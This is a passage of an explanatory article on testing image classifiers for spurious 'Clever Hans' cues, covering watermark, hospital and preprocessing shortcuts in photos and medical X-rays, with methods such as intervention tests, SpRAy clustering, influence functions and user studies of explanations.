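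Removing the cue from a photo tests whether the prediction for that photo depended on it, and adding the cue to photos of another class tests whether it can produce the label there. A developer needs both tests because either can miss a cue that the other finds. In the earlier constructed example, either a tag or a coloured border was enough to add 4 points to the score. Erasing the tag from a photo with both therefore leaves the score unchanged, while adding the tag to a photo with neither raises it by 4.

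Removing the tag can also change a prediction even when adding it does not. Suppose a classifier uses the tag only if the photo also shows grass. Adding the tag to a photo of a car on a city street would then change nothing, but removing it from a photo of a horse in a field would change the prediction. The sports car in the real test stood on a meadow. The untagged version shows that the meadow alone was not enough to produce "horse", but finding out whether the tag has an effect without grass would require a tagged photo of a car on a street.

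Every edit also leaves traces, such as a smudge where the tag was or a hard edge around a pasted one, and the classifier may respond to those. To check for this, the developer should make a control edit by erasing or pasting a patch of the same size elsewhere in the photo. If erasing the tag lowers the score by 4 points and erasing other patches lowers it by 0.2 on average, the editing accounts for very little of the drop.

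Bach and colleagues used a similar comparison to check their heatmaps. They replaced parts of each photo's description with random content, starting with the parts the heatmap ranked highest, and recorded how far the score fell after each step. They repeated the test, replacing the parts in random order. The score fell faster in the heatmap's order, so the highlighted parts influenced the classifier more than randomly chosen parts.

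Varying the cue can show which of its properties matter. For the constructed tag, the developer could print a different agency's name, replace the name with meaningless letters, or move the tag to another corner.

A single changed label may be a fluke, especially on a photo with a score close to zero. The constructed tagged horse scores only 0.5, so any edit that lowers the score by more than that will change the label. The developer should repeat the test on many photos and record both the average change in score and the share of labels that change. Small samples are particularly unreliable for ruling out a cue. If adding the tag changes the label on none of 30 randomly chosen photos, it could still change the label on almost 10% of all such photos, at the usual 95% confidence level.

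### The spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn the insertion test into a single number. They take inputs that do not contain the cue *c* and that the classifier does not already assign to *j*, the class that goes with the cue. The spurious score is the probability that adding the cue moves such an input to that class:

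spurious score = P(label(*x* with *c*) = *j* | *x* lacks *c* and label(*x*) ≠ *j*)

To test explanation methods, the researchers needed networks that definitely relied on a known cue. For example, they added a hospital tag reading "MGH" to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty and trained networks to predict the age group. They called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for any of three cues (a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. Many real classifiers may fall between these limits, and the developer has to decide how much reliance on a cue is acceptable.

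The constructed bird-and-horse classifier has a spurious score of 1 because it labels all 500 untagged photos "horse", and adding a tag changes every label to "bird". A rule based only on the animal has a score of 0.

However, a low spurious score can hide a serious fault. Consider another constructed classifier, in which the tag counts for half as much:

*s* = −2 + 2 × tag + 1.5 × feathers − 1.5 × mane

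This classifier labels 99% of the photos correctly. Its only errors are the 10 untagged birds, which score −0.5. Adding a tag to an untagged horse raises its score from −3.5 to −1.5, so the label stays "horse". Adding one to an untagged bird raises its score to 1.5, which changes the label to "bird". Only 10 of the 500 untagged photos change label, so the spurious score is 0.02, well inside the "normal" range. Yet removing the tag from the 490 tagged birds would change all their labels to "horse". Reporting the result separately for each group and also running the removal test would expose the problem.

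### Words in message headers

Text is often easier to edit than a photo. In the newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues explained with LIME, the suspected cues were words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". Since "Posting" appeared almost only in posts about atheism, a classifier could use the word to predict the topic, and the explanation suggests that this one did.

In an intervention test, the developer would delete the header words from posts about atheism and add them to posts about Christianity. The classifier used only individual words and ignored their order, so deleted words need no replacement. The header words should be deleted together, since "Posting" and "Host" often appear in the same line and either might be enough to drive the prediction. As a control, the developer would delete the same number of ordinary words.

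A negative result would rule out only the words tested. Ribeiro and colleagues report that, even with the headers removed, the classifier picked out the names of people who posted often. It would have passed a test for "Posting" but still failed on posts by other people. To test the names, a developer could swap them between the two newsgroups without changing the arguments.

### Testing pneumonia X-rays at other hospitals

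An X-ray may contain information about the hospital, the scanner and the patient's position that the developer can't easily erase. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at the Indiana University network. Recognising that an image came from Mount Sinai would therefore help a classifier predict pneumonia.

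The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random image with the disease a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.931 on new images from both, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The same network had an AUC of 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did much better on the mixture because telling the hospitals apart helps there. Ranking the mixed images only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861.

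Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It could use the metal tokens that technicians place beside patients to mark left and right, but erasing them would leave many other clues. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of the regions, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

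Zech and colleagues could not remove the cue from the images, so they changed how well it predicted pneumonia. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying only how much the rate differed between the hospitals. They trained a network on each set and tested it on new images from the same hospitals and on images from Indiana.

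| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the networks did about equally well everywhere. The more the rates differed, the better the networks did at the hospitals they had trained on, but they did no better in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the value of 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730. The rise at the training hospitals is much clearer, and it is hard to explain unless the networks used the hospital as a cue.

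A drop in performance at a new hospital is weaker evidence by itself, because the three hospital systems labelled their images differently and treated different kinds of patients, which could also lower the AUC. Performance can even fall within one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports AUCs of 0.76 and 0.67 for a COVID-19 classifier tested on two sets of X-rays from the same institution, collected over different but overlapping periods.

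Using data from a single hospital does not remove the problem either. Zech and colleagues trained a network that perfectly distinguished portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

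### Swapping markers on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. Joseph Janizek, who helped investigate the problem, told his University of Washington department that such a system can "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology" (Allen School, 2021).

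DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this kind of training. Their first collection combined 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with negative images from the NIH. Their second used positive and negative images from the same region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer spurious cues. Networks trained on either collection had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from that collection, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other.

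The researchers also tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better, and neither did models tested with a stricter definition of the disease, under which the Spanish images counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the left and right markers, whose style differed between sources. DeGrave and colleagues therefore swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. They measured the output in log odds, as in the constructed example, so 0 means a probability of 50%.

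The positive image's score fell from 10.00 to 4.37 when it received the negative image's marker. The negative image's score rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to just under 50%. The predicted label stayed the same for both images, so counting only changed labels would have missed this large effect.

As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and calculated

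*p* = (*r* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of random swaps and *r* is the number that had a larger effect than the marker. For the positive image, *p* was 0.000999, so none of the 1,000 random swaps lowered the output as much. For the negative image it was 0.005, which means that four random swaps raised the output more. These *p*-values show that the marker matters more than most patches in this pair of images, but they say nothing about how often that is true across the collection.

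The same method works for a cue that is part of the patient's body. The shoulders tended to appear at the top edge of the positive images and slightly lower in the negative ones. Moving the shoulder region of a negative image to the top corners raised the image's log odds from −11.24 to −4.77, and again only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. The network still classified the image as negative, so its prediction depended only partly on the position of the shoulders.

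DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at another hospital can miss a spurious cue if the cue works there too. Networks can detect a patient's sex and whether the X-rays passed through the body from front to back or back to front, even at hospitals they were not trained on. If hospitals everywhere use portable scanners for their sickest patients, and those scanners take most of the front-to-back images, a classifier could rely on the direction of the X-rays and still pass every external test.

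### Matching patients on scanner and hospital variables

Matching can test for cues that occur at every hospital, if someone has recorded them. The developer selects test images so that the suspected cue is equally common in both classes, without editing the images. In the constructed collection, the developer could test on 10 photos from each of the four groups. Half the birds and half the horses would then have a tag, and the tag-only rule would score 50%.

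Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, applied this to 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. Their image classifier detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. From the same images, they could predict the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority with an AUC of 0.79. Hospital variables such as these, without any image, predicted fractures better than the image classifier did, with an AUC of 0.89.

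For each of the 207 test images with a fracture, the researchers then chose an image without one, from a patient who was as similar as possible on the recorded variables. They repeated the test with longer and longer lists of variables:

| Variables used for matching | AUC of the image classifier |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
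| All patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the classifier did no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Researchers who match at all have usually matched only on age and sex, which would have made this classifier look sound.

This result partly reflects how Badgeley and colleagues built the classifier. To compare many models quickly, they reduced each image to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised it in ten numbers. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those numbers. The classifier therefore had little information about the bone to use instead of the scanner. It also had only 572 fracture images to learn from.

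Matching could make any classifier look worse, because it selects healthy patients who resemble those with fractures. To check this, the researchers repeated the test on a hip fracture classifier from Gale and colleagues in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 whether the healthy patients were chosen at random or fully matched. It was trained on about twice as many images, with a fracture rate of 12%, and it first cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at a higher resolution. However, fewer recorded variables were available for matching, so this test was less demanding.

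*A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* (2026) describes a model that uses Swedish registry data, without hip images, to predict hip fractures over the following year with an AUC of 0.89. Forecasting a fracture is a different task from finding one on an X-ray, but the result suggests that a classifier might gain a lot by inferring a patient's age and medical history from the image.

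Matching is impossible for properties that nobody recorded, such as the sharpness of an image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) instead trains a "detective" network for each such property and tests whether it can separate a collection's positive images from its negative ones. Differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This shows only that a classifier trained on COVIDx could use sharpness. To find out whether a particular classifier does, a developer can sharpen or blur its test images and see whether its predictions change.

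## Finding how many predictions are affected and where the cue came from

An intervention test shows whether a cue changes the labels of the photos a developer edits. To choose a repair, the developer also needs to know how many other predictions depend on the cue and how the classifier came to use it. One heatmap cannot show either, because a classifier can use different features for different photos, such as the tag for one horse and the mane for the next.

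Opening a few more heatmaps may not help. In the constructed collection, only 10 of the 500 horse photos have a tag, so a developer who looks at 20 random horse photos will see no tag about two-thirds of the time. Averaging all 500 heatmaps is no better, since the bright corner would fade to about 2% of its strength.

### A simple ratio for a whole class

The PASCAL VOC photos come with a box around each object. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the boxes to measure how much a classifier relies on the background:

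μ = (average relevance of pixels outside the boxes) / (average relevance of pixels inside the boxes)

Both averages include only pixels with positive relevance. The researchers calculated μ for each photo and then averaged it over the class. If μ is above 1, a background pixel contributes more on average than a pixel on the object.

For most classes, the ratio was much higher for the Fisher vector classifier than for the neural network. The network's exceptions were mainly indoor objects, such as chairs, dining tables and sofas. These often appear in the same photo, so the network can use one as evidence for another.

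The ratio is easy to calculate but can understate a small cue. Suppose a tag covers 200 pixels with a total relevance of 4, while the horse covers 4,000 pixels with a total of 2. If no other pixel has positive relevance, μ is 0.02 / 0.0005 = 40. Now suppose the other 5,800 background pixels have a faint positive relevance that adds up to 0.2. The ratio falls to 1.4, although the tag contributes as much as before. The ratio also doesn't show which part of the background matters, or whether the classifier uses it in every photo or only in some.

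### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to sort the heatmaps of a whole class into groups with similar patterns. It works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every photo in the class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small grid by adding up the relevance in each cell. The researchers used 20 by 20 cells, but grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
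3. Build a similarity graph by linking each heatmap to the *k* heatmaps most like it. For *n* photos, the researchers set *k* to log(*n*).
4. Calculate the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph.
5. Sort the eigenvalues and look for a sudden jump, called an eigengap, which indicates the number of groups.
6. Use the eigenvectors to assign each heatmap to a group, or cluster.
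7. Look at the photos and heatmaps in each cluster and decide whether the highlighted feature should matter.

The matrix in step 4 is the graph Laplacian,

*L* = *D* − *W*

where *W* has a 1 for every linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair, and *D* lists the number of links of each heatmap along its diagonal. An eigenvector of *L* is a list with one number per heatmap that *L* only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The number of eigenvalues equal to 0 is the number of completely separate groups.

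In a constructed example with four heatmaps, A is linked to B and C is linked to D. The eigenvalues of *L* are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. In real data, the groups usually overlap a little. If B and C also have a weak link of strength 0.1, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is exactly 0, but the jump from the second to the third still indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.095 is roughly (1, 0.9, −0.9, −1), and its signs separate A and B from C and D. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of *L*, which let them compare classes with different numbers of photos.

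For the Fisher vector classifier's horse photos, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and again after the fourth. The clusters corresponded to four strategies for recognising a "horse":

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting a source tag in portrait-format photos
- detecting wooden hurdles and other features of riding competitions
- detecting a source tag in landscape-format photos

The tag probably forms two clusters because it falls in different cells of the grid in the two formats. Clustering the photos themselves grouped them by scene and colour and did not isolate the tag, because most of the pixels in a tagged photo look like those of any other horse photo. The neural network's heatmaps formed a single connected group.

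The researchers also compared how many horses each classifier found in photos with and without a tag, and with and without hurdles. The Fisher vector classifier found considerably more horses when there was a tag, while the tag made little difference to the network. Both did better on photos with hurdles, but the network's heatmaps highlighted the riders' knees and the horses, seen from the front in mid-jump. Comparing accuracy alone would have wrongly attributed the network's improvement to the hurdles.

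The size of a cluster gives a first estimate of how many predictions a cue affects. The developer still has to confirm the estimate by editing photos from the cluster, as in the tests that removed the tag from horse photos.

### Searching the 1,000 classes of ImageNet

Comparing eigenvalues by eye is feasible for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore gave each class a score for how clearly its heatmaps separate into clusters:

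τ = average of *R*(*C*) over several clusterings *C*

*R*(*C*) is high when the cluster centres are far apart compared with the spread within each cluster. The researchers averaged over several clusterings because they did not know the right number of clusters in advance.

To check the score, they looked for suspicious cues by eye in the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign of such a cue. In the other two samples, the ranking was close to random, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes had cues. A developer can use τ to decide which classes to inspect first, but a low score doesn't rule out a suspicious cue.

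The search turned up many kinds of artefact in the photos that a standard network, VGG-16, had learned from:

| Class | Suspicious feature |
|---|---|
| Garbage truck | Watermark in the lower left corner |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the middle, and a second watermark at the bottom right |
| Jigsaw puzzle | The same pattern of puzzle-piece outlines |
| Mountain bike | Grey border with a watermark |
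| Laptop | The same computer-drawn lid, from the same angle |
| Stole (a kind of shawl) | Mannequin heads, and rounded corners on some photos |
| Swimming trunks | Men's bare upper bodies |

Some of these are harder to judge than a watermark. A man's chest often appears above swimming trunks, but it isn't part of them. The chest cluster separated most clearly when Anders and colleagues analysed relevance at an intermediate layer of the network instead of at the pixels. Even there, it ranked third in its contribution to the separation, behind two clusters of ordinary swimming trunks, so a person has to inspect the clusters.

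The researchers then measured how much some of the artefacts mattered by pasting each one into every validation photo from 100 classes. They tested networks that they had trained a little further on unaltered photos, so that they could compare the results with their later repairs. Accuracy collapsed when they added the jigsaw pattern. The garbage truck watermark and the small carton watermark, which also appears in many other classes, had only slight effects. An artefact can therefore form a striking cluster and still have little effect on accuracy.

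A mannequin head looks different in every photo, so pasting in one copy is a poor test. Anders and colleagues used a concept direction, which is a direction in a network's internal activations that tracks a concept. To find it, they trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of stole photos with mannequin heads from those without. They then mixed this direction into the activations of other photos and scaled each photo's scores so that the largest had a magnitude of 1. At one layer, the average score of the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. The mixture was half original activations and half concept direction, which is a large change, so a real mannequin head may have a smaller effect.

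Anders and colleagues also tested whether a developer could skip the heatmaps and look for unusual activations. They put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane photos in a training set, and a method that looks for outliers in the activations ranked the patched photos hardly better than chance. The same method worked perfectly on a deliberate attack, in which they added the patch to photos of other classes and relabelled those photos "airplane". The patch was then the only evidence for the label, whereas an ordinary spurious cue appears next to a real aeroplane, so photos with it do not stand out.

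SpRAy missed some planted cues too. For each of the ten digits, Anders and colleagues coloured 20% of that digit's images and trained a network. When they coloured every test image, the network trained with coloured 8s often mistook other digits for an 8, but its heatmaps had not separated into groups. The heatmaps of the network trained with coloured 1s separated well, although the colour caused comparatively little confusion.

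### Cues that overlap the object

SpRAy normally groups heatmaps by where the relevance lies, which is little help if the cue covers the object. Suppose the agency in the constructed example prints its name across the horse's neck. The letters contribute +4 to the "bird" score and the mane contributes −1.5, so a coarse heatmap shows +2.5 for the neck, which makes the mane look like evidence for "bird".

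Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From attribution maps to human-understandable explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, split a heatmap by concept as well as by place. Their method passes relevance down from the output as usual until it reaches a chosen layer. There it keeps the relevance of one unit, or a few related units, and sets the rest to 0 before continuing to the pixels. The rule for that layer is

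*R*ᵢ(*c*) = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) × δⱼ(*c*) × *R*ⱼ

where δⱼ(*c*) is 1 if unit *j* belongs to concept *c* and 0 if it does not. The rest of the formula is the ordinary rule for layer-wise relevance propagation. If one unit in the constructed network responds to lettering and another to manes, the first produces a heatmap with +4 on the letters and the second a heatmap with −1.5 on the mane. The heatmaps for all the units in a layer add up to the ordinary heatmap.

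To find out what a unit represents, the developer looks at the photos in which it received the most relevance and at the regions it responded to. If those regions all contain lettering, the developer can add up the unit's relevance for each photo in the class, wherever the letters appear, and sort the photos by this total. That gives an estimate of how many predictions the lettering supports. The estimate will be poor if the unit responds to several unrelated things or if many units each detect some of the lettering.

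A dictionary of learned features can help by splitting the activations into many more directions than there are units. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a public dictionary of 6,144 features to study a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars, where the cue was the railway tracks. Its method ranks the features by making counterfactual photos and checking whether they flip the classifier's label, so the ranking already includes a kind of intervention test.

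### Tracing an error to training examples

Once the developer knows the cue, they next need to find out where the classifier learned it. For the constructed tagged horse, the developer could remove one training photo, retrain the classifier and see whether the prediction changes. Doing this for every photo would take 1,000 training runs.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to estimate the result without retraining. If *L* is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, then removing training example *z* changes the loss on test example *t* by about

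(1 / *n*) × ∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

where *n* is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) describes how *z* pushed the weights during training. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and multiplying by its inverse converts the push into the distance that the weights would move. The gradient ∇*L*(*t*) then converts this movement into a change in the loss on *t*. If the result is negative, removing *z* would reduce the error on *t*, so *z* contributed to the mistake.

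A rough calculation for the constructed classifier, using only the weight of the tag, shows how to read these values. The gradient of that weight on a tagged photo is the predicted probability of "bird", minus 1 if the photo shows a bird. It is 0.62 for the misclassified horse and −0.03 for a tagged bird in the training set. Their product is about −0.02, so removing the bird would slightly reduce the error on the misclassified horse. For another tagged horse in the training set, the product is 0.62 × 0.62, or about 0.38, so removing it would increase the error.

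Each tagged horse therefore has about 20 times as much influence as each tagged bird, but the 490 tagged birds together outweigh the 10 tagged horses by about 9 to 4. A developer who looked only at the ten most influential photos would see the horses that counteract the fault and none of the birds that cause it. When a cue appears throughout a collection, it makes more sense to add up the influence of whole groups.

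A single training example can strongly affect a prediction when the training data contains very few examples from the relevant group. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed most of the children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then made many errors on children. For one of these errors, each of those four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

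The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that *H* has an inverse, which is realistic for simple models but usually not for deep networks. *H* also has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid storing the whole matrix, but their estimates for deep networks are still approximations. Basu, Pope and Feizi found that these estimates were often inaccurate (*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, 2021). Even an accurate estimate only identifies influential photos, so the developer still has to work out which features they have in common.

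Records of where the data came from are often more useful. The tagged horse photos in PASCAL VOC all came from one horse-themed online collection. In the early COVID-19 X-ray collections, the source often determined the label, which the Allen School researchers call "worst-case confounding". Developers can check for this before training by tabulating sources against labels.

The source can also affect recordings in ways that nobody hears or sees. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a paper on medical speech data, cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which a classifier detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of recordings. Those parts contained no speech, so the classifier must have used another difference between the patients' recordings and the others, such as background noise.

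### Cues from preprocessing

Sometimes the cue isn't in the original photos. SpRAy found such a case in the neural network that hadn't used the source tag in horse photos. The eigenvalues for its "aeroplane" class had several large gaps, and one small cluster of heatmaps was bright along the top and bottom edges of the photos.

The network needed square inputs, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had shrunk each photo to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the missing area by repeating the border pixels. Many aeroplane photos show a plane against a clear sky, and in these the padding became a plain blue band. The network had learned to use this band as evidence for an aeroplane.

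The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the problem. The ratio of relevance outside the boxes to relevance inside them didn't reveal it either. That ratio was fairly low for aeroplanes because the network mostly used the planes themselves, with the padding as additional evidence.

To confirm the cue, the researchers tried other ways of making the photos square. On aeroplane photos, random noise in the padded area reduced the average "aeroplane" score the most. A single random colour reduced it less, which suggests that the network responded more strongly to an even surface. On photos without aeroplanes, a band of sky blue raised the score, while mirrored image content, noise and cropping lowered it. The effect was stronger for bands at the top and bottom than for bands at the sides. This makes sense because photos taken looking up at a plane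 often show only sky above and below it.

Changing the padding is easy once a developer knows about it, but it is harder to tell what a preprocessing step has added when the step also removes irrelevant material. In *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied skull-stripping, in which software removes the skull and other non-brain tissue from a brain scan. They selected 990 scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people, matched by age and sex, from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a widely used collection of MRI scans.

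To learn which features mattered, the researchers trained networks on whole-head and skull-stripped scans. They also converted both kinds to pure black and white at three brightness thresholds, which removed the contrast between grey and white matter but kept the shapes. The threshold percentages in the left column are relative to the typical brightness of white matter.

| Threshold for black and white | Accuracy on whole-head scans | Accuracy on skull-stripped scans |
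|---|---|---|
| None (original greyscale) | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Removing all the greyscale detail from skull-stripped scans made little difference. The heatmaps were brightest along the boundary of the brain tissue, so the networks relied mainly on its outline. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that traces of the skull-stripping were one of the main cues.

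The evidence for this is weaker than for the aeroplane padding. Brains shrink in Alzheimer's disease, so the outline contains real evidence of the disease as well as any marks left by the software. Skull-stripping may also have raised accuracy by removing irrelevant tissue. The whole-head scans reached 78.0% at the highest threshold without skull-stripping. A more direct test would be to process the same scans with a different skull-stripping program and see which predictions change.

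Other traces of processing are invisible and cover the whole photo, so a heatmap is unlikely to reveal them. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail. They defined 22 compression settings, assigned one to each ImageNet class and varied the share of training photos that received their class's setting. As this share rose, the networks became more accurate on test photos with the same link between class and compression. Their accuracy on ordinary test photos fell noticeably once the link in the training photos was strong.

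The networks also became better at recognising traces that the researchers had not linked to the classes, such as resizing and the make of the camera. Natural collections also contain links between traces and classes, though weaker ones. For example, Stojnić and colleagues found that in a large set of captioned web images, photos of football were taken at longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land.

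### Cues from pretrained encoders

Many developers do not train a whole network. They take an encoder, a network that someone else has already trained to turn a photo into a list of numbers, and train only a small classifier on top. If Φ(*x*) is the encoder's output for photo *x*, a linear classifier computes

score = *w* · Φ(*x*) + *b*

and training adjusts only *w* and *b*. The classifier never has access to the photo itself. If the encoder discards the shape of a fish, no choice of *w* can bring it back.

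The encoder can also make a spurious cue easier to use. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, 10 for a tag and 1 for feathers. The classifier needs a weight of only 0.4 to add 4 points for the tag, but a weight of 4 to add the same for feathers. Training usually starts from small weights and often penalises large ones, so the classifier tends to rely on the tag if both features predict the label.

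Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such cues in encoders trained without class labels. They measured the similarity of two photos by the dot product Φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*′) and explained it with BiLRP, which extends layer-wise relevance propagation to pairs of photos. BiLRP shows which pairs of patches, one from each photo, made the encoder treat the photos as similar. The developer can use it without labels and without deciding in advance what the encoder is for.

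CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with their captions, treated two photos of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the lower left corner. Text in an image often helps to identify its caption, which would explain why CLIP relies on it. In photos of people holding fish, CLIP relied on the faces. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two encoders trained to match different crops of the same photo, also relied on the people, not the fish. A person in the middle of a photo is usually enough to match its crops.

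The researchers then trained linear classifiers on the encoders' outputs to distinguish 8 kinds of truck or 16 kinds of fish from ImageNet. They tested the truck classifiers again after adding the logo to every photo. For fish, they kept only photos with people and rebalanced the classes, so that the presence of a person no longer helped predict the class. The last row of the table shows results for a network of the same design that learned from class labels.

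| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every photo | Fish, original | Fish, only photos with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck results are clearer than the fish results. All four classifiers saw the same truck photos, and the logo barely affected three of them, so it can't have hidden much of the trucks. CLIP's drop must come largely from how it encodes text. The result also fits the ImageNet search by Anders and colleagues, in which the garbage truck watermark had little effect on another network trained with labels. The fish test changed the selection of photos as well as the cue, and even the network trained with labels lost 2 percentage points.

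PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images, had a similar problem. Kauffmann and colleagues used it to detect COVID-19 in X-rays from two sources, the NIH and a public collection on GitHub. Average accuracy over the two classes was 88.6%, but it was 75.2% on the GitHub images alone, where the classifier wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the COVID-negative images (only 10 of 25). BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP rated pairs of COVID-19 images as similar because of the text printed on them.

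BIFOLD, the institute behind the study, reports in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP. Any other classifier built on CLIP could inherit it too, so a fault in one popular encoder can spread to many applications. To find out whether a cue comes from the encoder, a developer can train the same classifier on a different encoder and repeat the intervention test, as in the truck experiment. If the cue no longer affects the predictions, the reliance on it came at least partly from the first encoder.

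Kauffmann and colleagues also found Clever Hans behaviour in a model that looks for defects in manufactured products. The model learns only from photos of intact products and reports a defect if a new photo differs too much from the most similar training photos. Explanations of its predictions highlighted the real defects, but fine-grained noise across the background also contributed to the defect score. When the researchers switched to a method of shrinking the photos that smooths out such noise, the scores of all the photos fell. The share of defective products that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the quality of the photos had improved.

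## How often explanations miss a hidden cue or raise a false alarm

People found most of the faults described so far by recognising the cue in an explanation. These successes don't show how often explanations fail, because unnoticed cues go unreported. Researchers have therefore planted cues in training data, so that they know which classifiers rely on them, and checked what the explanations show. An explanation can miss a cue that the classifier uses, or raise a false alarm by highlighting a cue that the classifier ignores.

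### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known favourable result comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately built a bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies. They hand-picked 20 training photos so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

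Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course then looked at ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered both questions again after seeing LIME explanations of the same photos.

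| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study supports only the claim that explanations can help people with some training recognise a visible cue in a small, well-chosen set of photos. No group answered twice without seeing explanations, so part of the change may have come from taking a second look. The classifier's two errors were also a strong hint, and almost half the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation. Since nobody judged a sound classifier, the study could not measure false alarms.

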